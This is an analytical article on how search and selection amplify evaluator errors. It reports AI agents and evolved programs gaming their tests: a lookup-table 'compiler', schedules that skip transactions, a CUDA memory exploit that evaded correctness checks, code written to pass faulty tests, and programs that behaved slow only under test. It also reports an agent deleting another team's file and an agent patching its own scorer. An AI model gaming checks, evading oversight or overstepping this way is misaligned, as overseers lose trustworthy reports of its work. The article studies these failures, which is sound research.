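If an evaluator is roughly right about most attempts but wrong about the best-scoring ones, increasing selection keeps raising the measured score while true quality peaks and then falls. This is called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judgment, trained other reward models on its preferences, and optimized against those. Because they could also score outputs with the gold model, they could see where the two scores diverged.

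Wahi gives an example small enough to compute exactly. A model has five possible outputs. The most common one, at 50%, is worthless, and the best one has a true quality of 0.9 and appears 16% of the time. The evaluator ranks the outputs sensibly except for the two rarest, with chances of 3.5% and 0.5%, which get the two highest scores although their true qualities are only 0.4 and 0.1. Best-of-N then gives these averages:

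| Attempts | Measured score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A handful of attempts is enough for best-of-N to avoid the worthless output, which more than doubles true quality. Larger batches usually contain one of the overrated outputs, and best-of-N picks it. At 1,000 attempts, the selected output gets a perfect score from the evaluator but is worse than a single random attempt.

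Other mistakes give other curves. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, work out which shapes are possible. Rank all the attempts a model might make by measured score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let $r(u)$ be the average true quality of attempts at rank $u$. The expected true quality of the attempt that best-of-N returns is

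$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

The factor $N u^{N-1}$, which also appeared in the N-fold limit, shifts the weight toward the top of the ranking as $N$ grows. Khalaf and colleagues prove that the resulting curve changes direction at most once, so true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. In Wahi's example, it falls throughout if the evaluator gives its top score to the common, worthless output instead of the rare ones. Khalaf and colleagues call their theorem the inevitability of reward hacking, which seems too strong because the theorem allows a curve that never falls.

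An evaluator can be wrong about every attempt without changing which one best-of-N selects. In Wahi's example, the evaluator adds the same constant to every score, so it ranks the attempts exactly as a perfect evaluator would, and only the reported score is wrong.

Random error is somewhere in between. Khalaf and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Suppose a search times 1,000 equally fast programs, with a random error of about 2% in each measurement. The best reading will be about 6% too good. Choosing that program does no harm, since the others are no faster, but the reported improvement doesn't exist. Timing the winner again would reveal this error, but not a loophole, which gets the same wrong score every time.

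Khalaf and colleagues also tested for overoptimization in real text. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the evaluator's ranking among the top few percent. True quality rose and then fell as $N$ increased. Even when only the top 5% were affected, a softer rule that sometimes picks lower-ranked responses did about 10% better than best-of-N with around 50 or more samples. They then trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, in some cases deliberately making a quarter of the preferences wrong, and true quality again rose and then fell in some of those runs. As in the work of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, "true" quality means the score from another model, so these experiments show how two evaluators' scores diverge under selection but don't directly show what a person would think of the results.

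### Programs that evolved without a language model

Researchers who evolve programs knew about this long before language models could write code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolution experiments that surprised the people running them. Three concern GenProg, a system that repairs software. It makes random changes to a faulty program, runs a suite of tests on each version, and makes more new versions from those that pass more tests.

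In one experiment, the faulty program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In another, the evaluator compared each program's output with the correct output, which it read from text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers inspected them by hand and found that they were still broken. One version had deleted the text files when it ran, and without them the evaluator gave perfect scores to that version and the other programs. In a third project, a limit on processor use led to programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses no processor time. The researchers changed the scoring or forbade the behavior in these cases, and GenProg then produced real repairs.

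The formulas above can also understate the problem because they assume independent attempts. When the files were deleted, a single program changed the evaluator for all the others, and the chance of a false perfect score jumped from almost nothing to near certainty.

An evolutionary loop makes the problem worse because it builds on the loopholes it finds. FunSearch, for example, favors the highest-scoring cluster of programs when it chooses parents. When it periodically clears its weak islands, which are separate populations of programs, it would copy a top-scoring loophole to the new ones. An evolutionary search can also keep a half-finished trick that earns some extra score and complete it later. Wachi and colleagues expect that searches of this kind may amplify an evaluator's errors more than independent sampling does, but their results cover only independent attempts.

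After one flaw in an evaluator is fixed, search may find another. Krcah, one of the contributors to the collection, wanted simulated creatures to evolve jumping and scored them by the greatest height of their center of gravity. Some grew into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, and evolution produced tall, top-heavy poles that toppled over and swung their feet into the air. During a collaboration with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, evolution put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next result broke a different law of physics, and they gave up on the collaboration.

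One account looks a lot like the evasion of oversight. Ofria, who studied self-copying programs, wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. The system paused after every mutation, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Giving the test the same random inputs as the normal environment helped only partly. Some programs now did the speed-boosting tasks at random, perhaps half the time, so they had a chance of testing as slow and running fast afterward. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the normal environment. Many people would suspect deception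 if a language model did badly on a test and well outside it, but Ofria's programs behaved this way without any beliefs about being tested.

Lehman and colleagues picked these anecdotes from 90 submissions for being surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often evolution games its evaluator. But one well-documented case is enough to show what gaming requires.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case with a language model comes from Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in which language models translate operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. An evolutionary loop then tries to make the kernels faster. The evaluator checks each kernel's output against PyTorch's and measures its speed. The pipeline matched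 or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those 186. For a few operations, the reported speedup was 50 times or more.

Speed is a graded score, and a kernel that skips the work will usually be faster than one that does it. If the correctness check misses such kernels, they will usually rise to the top of the ranking, which is the bad case in the table. Sakana had caught some of these kernels itself. Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company threw out some early results because the system had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. Lange and colleagues also say they checked their top kernels for accuracy and signs of cheating.

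The checks didn't stop the system from finding a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. A Twitter user called @main_horse helped to show this by testing the kernels after the release in February 2025. Within days Sakana apologized, promised to revise the paper and its results, and said it had made the evaluator more robust. In a statement that Halfacree quotes, Sakana said that kernels had avoided the check "in a number of cases" and that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The paper now describes these as a small percentage of cases, but they can still matter a lot if they supply the most impressive numbers.

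The tasks turned out to be a large part of the problem. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a September 2025 follow-up by much of the same team, reports that a newer version of the pipeline achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 of the original tasks. When the team removed the flawed tasks, more than 80 in all, the average fell by more than half, to 1.49 times. These results don't correct the February figures, because the pipeline was different.

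Two of their examples are not quite cheating in the usual sense. One task was to multiply by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off its diagonal, so the operation just scales each row. The benchmark's PyTorch code did this inefficiently. A kernel that simply scaled the rows was correct and ran 51 times as fast, but the comparison was misleading because the baseline was inefficient. Diagonal matrix multiplication was also one of the two operations that the February paper had singled out for speedups of 50 times or more.

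The other task included a softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. Here the list had only one number, so the softmax always gave 1, and the slow calculation before it had no effect on the output. The kernel skipped that calculation, used 1 directly, and ran about 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its answer was right for the task as written, but the people who wrote the task presumably wanted a fast version of the whole calculation, and this kernel would be useless for that.

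To repair the evaluation, Lange and colleagues excluded tasks whose outputs were close to zero or barely changed with the input, and tasks with inefficient reference code. They also built a benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests kernels with several kinds of input and starting values and measures speed in more than one way. Some overfitting remained even there. Kernels for two simple operations lost much of their advantage on input sizes that the search hadn't used.

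### Loopholes in the AlphaEvolve mathematics runs

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" when using AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One example is the function that dips below zero between the points the evaluator checks. Loopholes also came from using cheap language models whose answers were unreliable. They conclude that such searches need carefully designed evaluators.

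Their experience also shows why one can't simply avoid graded scores. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. The obvious score is the number of touching pairs, but a score based on the distances between the cylinders led to a faster and more successful search. A finer score gives the search more partial progress to build on, but it also creates more ways for a mistake in the evaluator to place a wrong answer above a right one.

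Mathematicians have an unusually good way to catch a false winner because they can check the finished object by other means. For one family of problems, Georgiev and colleagues asked a separate AI system, Deep Think, for a formula giving the size of each set that AlphaEvolve had constructed. They compared the formula with the sizes they had computed for several cases, and in one instance a third system turned the argument into a computer-checked proof. A construction that owed its score to a bug would be very unlikely to pass all these checks. When the proofs became too hard for the third system, the mathematicians checked them by hand.

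Most other fields, including safety work, lack anything so decisive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes using AlphaEvolve to design classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

### What a language model adds

GenProg gamed its tests without a language model or any representation of the tests or their purpose. It produced programs that passed by deleting the answers or returning nothing. This required only some chance of finding the loophole by accident and a rule that kept high scorers. AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer also have both, so the fact that one of them gamed its evaluator is, by itself, very weak evidence that the model understood the evaluator, let alone that it meant to cheat.

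The model also affects which loopholes a search finds. Selection can only pick a loophole that some attempt produces, and the rate $e$ depends on what generates the attempts. GenProg's loopholes were simple enough for random changes to produce. Random changes are far too unlikely to produce a trick that needs dozens of exact lines of code, but a model that has learned from a great deal of code might write it once in a thousand attempts. If a search finds a loophole of that kind, the model is mostly responsible.

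It can be hard to tell which kind one has. A memory exploit may require little sophistication. If the memory set aside for a kernel's output happens to contain the correct answer from an earlier run, a kernel that writes nothing will pass, and a simple bug is enough to produce such a kernel. The softmax kernel is better evidence of understanding. Its code includes a comment explaining that a softmax over a single value is always 1.0, so the model had apparently worked out why the shortcut was valid. But this isn't much evidence of an intent to deceive, because the comment states the shortcut openly, and leaving out calculations that don't affect the result is a normal part of making code faster.

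Attempts made before any selection are more informative than fixing the flaw and seeing whether the system finds another. That test can't settle the matter, because Krcah's creatures found another flaw with no understanding at all. If a model games an evaluator on its first attempt at a new task, the search around it can't be the cause, though rewards during its training might be. Whether the search or the model is the cause matters for safety. Removing the search gets rid of a loophole that depends on thousands of attempts, but a model that tends to look for loopholes will still have that tendency in every other system that uses it.

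## What changes the rate of gaming: the search, the model or both

Researchers can find out whether the search or the model is responsible for gaming by changing one and keeping the other fixed. They have varied the number of runs, the number of steps, the harness, the record of earlier attempts and the model itself in this way. Nearly all of the tasks involve writing code, because a second set of tests can then show whether a program deserves its score.

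### More runs of the same search

Oved and colleagues compared three evolutionary strategies with the same model and found a clear case of gaming. One task was to order 100 transactions so that they finish as quickly as possible, for each of three workloads. The evaluator checks that a schedule validly orders the transactions it contains, but not that it contains all 100, so a program can raise its score by leaving some out.

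In two of its 40 runs, the AdaEvolve strategy produced a program that scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99. Its top score was 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. A researcher with a smaller budget would probably have missed this. If runs are picked at random from the 40, the chance of including at least one of the two is 5% with one run, about 15% with three and about 44% with ten. (This is the pass@k estimator again, counting gaming runs instead of successes.) Oved and colleagues note that papers in this field usually report one run and sometimes up to three.

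These percentages are rough because two cases in 40 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.6% to 17% per run. The chance of finding the loophole in ten new runs could therefore be as low as 6% or as high as 84%. More runs don't make any single run more likely to game, but one gaming run would supply the top result, since this loophole outscores every honest schedule. More steps didn't raise the top score here, since AdaEvolve had already reached it by step 40 of 200.

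Gaming also distorted the comparison between strategies. On this task AdaEvolve had the best average for a single run, 4,766, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. But if both gaming runs scored about 21,000, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, the lowest of the three. OpenEvolve's best program used the loophole less, dropping about 45 transactions from one workload and completing the other two. When the strategies had 40 runs each, that was enough to put OpenEvolve ahead of EvoX, which came last with a best program that scheduled every transaction.

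| Task | Ranking with one run each | Ranking with 40 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling language-model servers | AdaEvolve, EvoX, OpenEvolve (nearly tied) | AdaEvolve, then EvoX and OpenEvolve tied |
| Planning data transfers | AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve, EvoX | EvoX, AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve |
| Scheduling transactions | AdaEvolve, EvoX, OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve, EvoX |
| Spreading points in a triangle | AdaEvolve, EvoX, OpenEvolve | EvoX, AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve |
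| Packing circles in a square | EvoX, AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve | EvoX, AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve |

A change in the ranking does not by itself show gaming. Oved and colleagues report no exploit on the data-transfer task, where EvoX rose from last to first. Keeping the best of 40 runs favors a strategy whose results vary a lot, and that variation can come from good ideas as well as loopholes.

It is also unclear whether AdaEvolve is more prone to gaming than the other two strategies. If the strategy made no difference, two extreme runs among the 120 would both come from the same strategy about a third of the time.

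### More steps within a run

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a Weco AI study listed by the ICLR conference in 2026, measured gaming as searches got longer. At each step, an agent edited code and received a public score, while the researchers calculated a private score that the agent never received. On 43 tasks from KernelBench, a set of graphics-chip kernels to speed up, the public score was the kernel's speed by itself, and the private score was the speed of training a whole neural network that used it. On ten problems from ALE-Bench, a set of difficult optimization puzzles, the public score came from a limited number of test cases and the private score from the full set.

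An outcome counted as gaming if the public score improved and the private score didn't. Across three models, 73.8% of KernelBench outcomes and 46.8% of ALE-Bench outcomes met this definition. On KernelBench, the rate rose from 26.4% at 10 steps to 57.8% at 100.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints the study in full, and the study's details make the rise harder to interpret. The 26.4% and 57.8% are the share of tasks with a public improvement minus the share with a private one. A run can count as gaming only after it has improved the public score, and more runs will have done so after 100 steps than after 10. Part of the rise could therefore come from searches that had not yet improved the public score at step 10.

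The definition also includes some legitimate work. Suppose a kernel takes up 1% of training time and the agent makes it 1.5 times as fast. This saves about a third of a percent of training time, which ordinary variation in timing can easily hide. If training then measures slightly slower than before, the study counts the kernel as gaming even though it works as it should. The public score did overstate the kernel's value, but the agent had not necessarily found an exploit.

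*SpecBench*, a later benchmark by the same researchers, has 30 tasks that ask an agent to build whole programs, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Held-out tests check the same features in combination. In a database task, for example, visible tests separately check joining two tables and grouping rows, and a held-out test may combine both in one query. Zhao and colleagues measure gaming as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

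As the search ran for more steps, the typical gap stayed above zero, and the gap in the worst tenth of runs often grew. The gap grew less consistently than on KernelBench, though. With Autoresearch, which repeatedly refines one program and keeps the best version so far, the typical gap stayed fairly flat.

One run shows how a longer search can replace a genuine solution with an exploit. OpenAI's Codex agent had to write a C compiler. At one point it had a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Another attempt in the same run put the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program only looked up its input in that table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search selected it over the real compiler because its visible score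 was higher.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together, such as a database that could join tables and group rows but couldn't group the rows of a joined table. Zhao and colleagues include this in their measure of gaming, though they acknowledge it isn't deliberate. It seems closer to unfinished work, but it would still mislead a developer who relied on the visible tests.

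### Self-critique and better tests

The KernelBench and ALE-Bench study also tried asking the model to catch its own gaming. During some runs, the model reviewed the history of the search and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it reported a problem, the harness added the warning to later prompts. The scores and the selection rule stayed the same. The results, averaged over the three models, were mixed:

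| When the model reviewed the search | Gaming on KernelBench | Gaming on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviews after 15% of steps helped while reviews after 10% or 20% didn't, for no obvious reason, so that result may not hold up. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense, because that is when a loophole would appear, but this schedule was the best option on KernelBench and the worst on ALE-Bench. A warning in the prompt also doesn't change the selection rule, which still rewards the trick.

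Zhao and colleagues changed the evaluator instead, by adding tests of combined features to the visible set. This cut the gap from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed it on several other tasks. More complete tests seem to help when the model can do the work but has had no feedback on the part those tests cover.

Outside the benchmark, they also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its gap was 14.5 points, while the median for unsupervised agents on the same task was 55. This comparison favors the supervised compiler because its developers had developed it using a large public test suite, and about half of the held-out tests come from that suite. Most of its failures were on tests of a kind the suite lacks, in which a compiler must reject an invalid program.

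### Rewriting the harness

Weco AI also published the main evidence against the view that more optimization always means more gaming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which one agent rewrites another agent's code. Weco AI was testing its own product, and the human-engineered agent it used for comparison was also its own.

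AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent works on a set of programming and machine-learning tasks with a fixed budget, guided by public scores, and submits one solution per task. The system scores each solution on private data that the inner agent never receives. In the outer loop, a second agent proposes a change to the inner agent's harness, and the system keeps the change only if the average private score beats the best so far. The inner agent always ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the outer agent on Claude Opus 4.7. Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 changes, and the system accepted seven.

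Srikanth and colleagues then measured gaming on kernel tasks that were not used to choose the rewrites. The inner agent made each kernel as fast as it could in isolation, and the researchers then used the kernel in training a language or image network. They counted gaming if the kernel's speedup in isolation was more than 1.02x but the kernel either crashed in training or kept less than half of that speedup. The rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for the version from step 47, 32% for the final version from step 85, and 39% for the human-engineered agent.

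Every agent used the same model and had 20 steps per task, so neither the model nor the number of steps can explain the fall. But the rates are based on only 38 combinations of a kernel and a network, and correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases. Combinations that share a kernel also aren't fully independent. The fall from 21 to 12 is fairly good evidence of a change, but the final agent and the human-engineered one differ by only three cases, which could easily be chance.

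A likely reason for the fall is that the system keeps public and private scores separate. An inner agent that finds a loophole in a public score gains nothing from it in the outer loop unless the loophole also works on the private data. About a quarter of the rewrites that the system scored and rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score, and a loop that selected on public scores might well have kept them. Some of those differences were probably noise, but selecting on public scores can also let loopholes through.

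The study doesn't identify which rewrite reduced gaming. One candidate is a sentence that the final version adds to every request for code, which tells the model that a private test will score its work and that it should prefer robust solutions. Instructions like this can have a large effect. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found that stricter prompts alone cut cheating on a cybersecurity benchmark from 33.0% to 8.5% on average, though they increased it for four of the 22 models. Another candidate is the new search policy. The original agent nearly always built on its highest-scoring program, whereas the final version keeps several approaches going, so a loophole found early is less likely to dominate the search.

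Srikanth and colleagues ruled out one change. The final version has a rule meant to avoid choosing a program with a single lucky score, but when they replayed it on other held-out tasks, it never altered the choice. A kernel that is no faster by itself can't count as gaming, so the rate could also fall partly because an agent finds fewer isolated speedups, which would be less encouraging.

Private scores protect the outer loop only if the rewritten agent can't influence them. In AIDE², this protection was incomplete. The private scoring script for one task crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final version of the agent includes a patch that prevents this. The patch was a legitimate repair, but an agent that can repair the scoring could also damage it, as GenProg did when it deleted the files of correct answers.

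AIDE² still shows that more optimization need not mean more gaming, since its outer loop added a great deal of optimization and gaming fell on tasks the loop had never used. The lookup-table compiler came from optimizing a visible score with a large loophole, whereas the outer loop optimized a score that was much harder to raise by a trick. The effect of more search therefore seems to depend heavily on which score guides it. The evidence so far covers only a single lineage of agents, because all the gaming figures come from one of the company's runs.

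### Showing the model what worked before

Evolutionary search puts earlier programs into the model's prompt, which can change what the model does next even before any selection. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested a related situation in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty visible test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to report a task it couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

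Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a file with their teammates' code from the previous round, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Vaid also varied what the agents could read about the cheat:

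- Without any example, adding a sentence that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68. (The 4 worked in teams with an empty record and the 30 worked alone.)
- Removing the "accepted" labels but leaving the code in place reduced copying only from 81 of 84 agents to 74.
- A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.
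- An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then had one in their record cheated anyway.

A model can therefore cheat without seeing an example if it is told what counts as success, and it can also copy an example that nobody has approved. Vaid's main explanation is that the label acts as permission. The other explanation is that the cheat shows the model a method, since it is the only code in the file that passes every test. The results with missing labels and with the reviewer suggest that the method matters a great deal.

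The prompts in an evolutionary search provide both the method and the approval, since they show high-scoring programs, often with their scores. But they present these programs as earlier versions of the same work, not as a teammate's. Vaid also tested this framing, and 72 of 84 agents copied the cheat when the record described it as their own earlier attempt, compared with all 84 when it described the same cheat as a teammate's. Agents also copied cheats written by other agents more often (48 of 84) than cheats written by the experimenter (11 of 84), and in an evolutionary search the model writes nearly all the examples.

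A loophole can also spread without the search preferring it, as long as the search keeps including a program that uses it in the model's prompts. With independent attempts, a loophole that turns up once in 1,000 attempts stays that rare however many times it has already appeared. But if one example in the prompt raises the chance to something like 90%, a search may take about 1,000 attempts to produce the first case and only one or two to produce the next.

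Vaid's experiments didn't include an evolutionary search, which probably matters. No honest solution could pass the faulty test, so the agents had to cheat or fail. In most searches the model can also raise its score honestly, and a good example may help it do so. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they mainly measure copying rather than how often a search finds a loophole. They also don't show whether the model improves a loophole over many rounds.

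Cheating carried over to new problems mainly when the agent stayed in the same conversation. When an agent moved on to a second problem in that conversation, with an empty record, 70% cheated if the first problem's record had contained an accepted cheat and 32% if it had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Many evolutionary searches start each model call afresh, so removing the loophole from the database might be enough to stop it from spreading, though Vaid didn't test this.

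### Different models on the same tasks

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the largest recent comparison of models. The company runs agents through the same 25 scenarios, all ordinary tasks, and reports the average share of runs in which they cheat. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of the 20 models, at 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

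This is nearly an eightyfold range, far larger than the effect of any change of harness in AIDE². But a search can offset much of the difference by making many attempts. If every attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra had a 0.8% chance of cheating, about 123 attempts would be as likely to include a cheat as a single attempt by Gemini 3.8 Flash. In practice the chance will differ between scenarios. An average of 0.8% could come from a model that cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. In that one scenario, ten attempts would include at least one cheat about 89% of the time.

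The differences probably come from training as well as ability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, concluded that cheating depends substantially on training techniques and not only on capability.

In Vaid's experiments, the effect of the shared record also depended on the model. The older gpt-4.1 cheated 9% of the time with no accepted cheat in the record and 86% of the time with one. The rate rose from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra and from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in its record, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it had evidently found the problem and wasn't just failing to copy the cheat.

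Opus 5.5 may still game some tasks despite that result. Zero cases in 84 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%, and at that rate a search with thousands of attempts would soon turn up cases. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from InternetUA, gives the model's rate on Gray Swan's scenarios as 4.1%. Vaid also cites another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

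The ranking of models by gaming rate can also change from one task to another. In the KernelBench and ALE-Bench study, without self-critique, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest gaming rate on kernels (84.0%) but the lowest on the optimization puzzles (33.3%), while GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest on kernels (70.5%) and the highest on the puzzles (55.7%). A single rate per model would hide these differences between tasks, although the puzzle ordering is uncertain because the results varied a lot between trials.

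In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues tested three coding agents with three search strategies and found that the best strategy depended on the agent. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points with all three strategies. Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch. OpenCode, an open-source agent that the researchers ran with several models, had its largest gap with AIDE, which expands the highest-scoring program in a tree of attempts.

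Zhao and colleagues conclude that the strategy mattered less than the model's general ability. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the held-out tests. This gap could mean that weaker models are more likely to game the tests, or only that they can't write programs whose features work together.

### How far the results can be compared

These sources use five different definitions, and some of them count work that involves no trick at all.

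| Source | What counts as gaming | Can honest but poor work count? |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | The public score improves and the private score doesn't | Yes |
| Srikanth and colleagues | A kernel gets faster by itself but crashes in training or keeps less than half of its speedup there | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | The visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate, with no yes-or-no label | Yes |
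| Vaid | Code that passes the faulty test by breaking the stated rules, usually confirmed by an AI reader | Rarely |
| Gray Swan | Tampering with the scorer, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary | Possibly |

The entry for Gray Swan follows Faisal's description, which includes an agent that freed disk space by deleting a file another team was using. The deletion was harmful, but it wasn't evaluator gaming, which here means exploiting a flaw in a scoring program. The AI Security Institute's definition is similarly broad. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, it covers any shortcut that the rules ban or that falls outside the task's scope. Oved and colleagues don't give a general rate of gaming. They inspected the best programs on one task after the scores looked too good.

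Comparisons within a study are safer, because the definition of gaming stays the same while one factor changes. Comparisons between studies can go wrong even when the benchmark and the company are the same. Suppose a kernel is 3 times as fast by itself but makes training only 1.2 times as fast. Srikanth and colleagues would count it as gaming, because less than half of the speedup carries over to training. Under the earlier Weco AI study's definition, it would not be gaming, because training did get faster. A kernel that is 1.01 times as fast by itself and makes no difference to training would be gaming under the Weco AI definition but not under the one Srikanth and colleagues use.

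AIDE²'s original agent reached a gaming rate of 55% in 20 steps, while the earlier study found 78.5% after 100 steps without self-critique. It would be a mistake to attribute the difference to the extra 80 steps, because the models, the agents and the definition of gaming also changed.

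## How dangerous-capability scores change with the search budget

If a safety test stops an agent at two million tokens before it has solved a hacking task, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent was incapable of the task or needed more tokens. One way to find out is to let the same model keep going and record when it succeeds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this on a large scale in a June 2026 study.

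*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks and added AISI's earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks. The results cover 12 models, though no benchmark was run on all of them. Token limits ranged from 5 million to 100 million per run, far more than most published evaluations allow, and each model attempted each task five times.

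The harness was deliberately simple. When a run's history grew too long for the model to read, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, so each run was itself a small search. On the five main benchmarks, the researchers tried two conditions. In one, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other, it received feedback on whether the answer was right, and the run ended at the first correct one. The cybersecurity tests used only the second condition.

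For each run $i$, let $s_i$ be 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise, and let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first got the answer right. The success curve is the share of $N$ runs that had succeeded by the time they had used $t$ tokens:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

The last factor is 1 if the success came within $t$ tokens and 0 if it came later. The curve cannot fall, because a run still counts as a success if the model finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one. Like pass@k, the curve is based on the assumption that someone can recognize the right answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

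To see whether a curve was still rising at the token limit $C$, they measured its growth over the last doubling:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{S(C)-S(C/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Growth is measured by how many percentage points the score gains per tenfold increase in tokens. It is called weak if it is below one point, which means that the last doubling of tokens added less than about 0.3 points.

### Where more tokens helped

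The gains beyond the usual published limits differed greatly between benchmarks. Scores rose by about 12 points each on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. They rose by 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs and additions to real software.

These figures are hard to compare because the study raised some limits much more than others. It gave HealthBench, a test of medical advice, 625 times its usual limit, but gave Terminal-Bench 2.0 only about 1.4 times its highest usual limit. The last column below adjusts for this by dividing each gain by the number of tenfold increases in its limit.

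| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

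McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on both software benchmarks have little room left to rise. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but Terminal-Bench scores were still rising nearly as fast as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were above the one-point threshold at Terminal-Bench's limit. The estimate of nine points is rough because it comes from a short stretch of the curve. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to less than one and a half problems.

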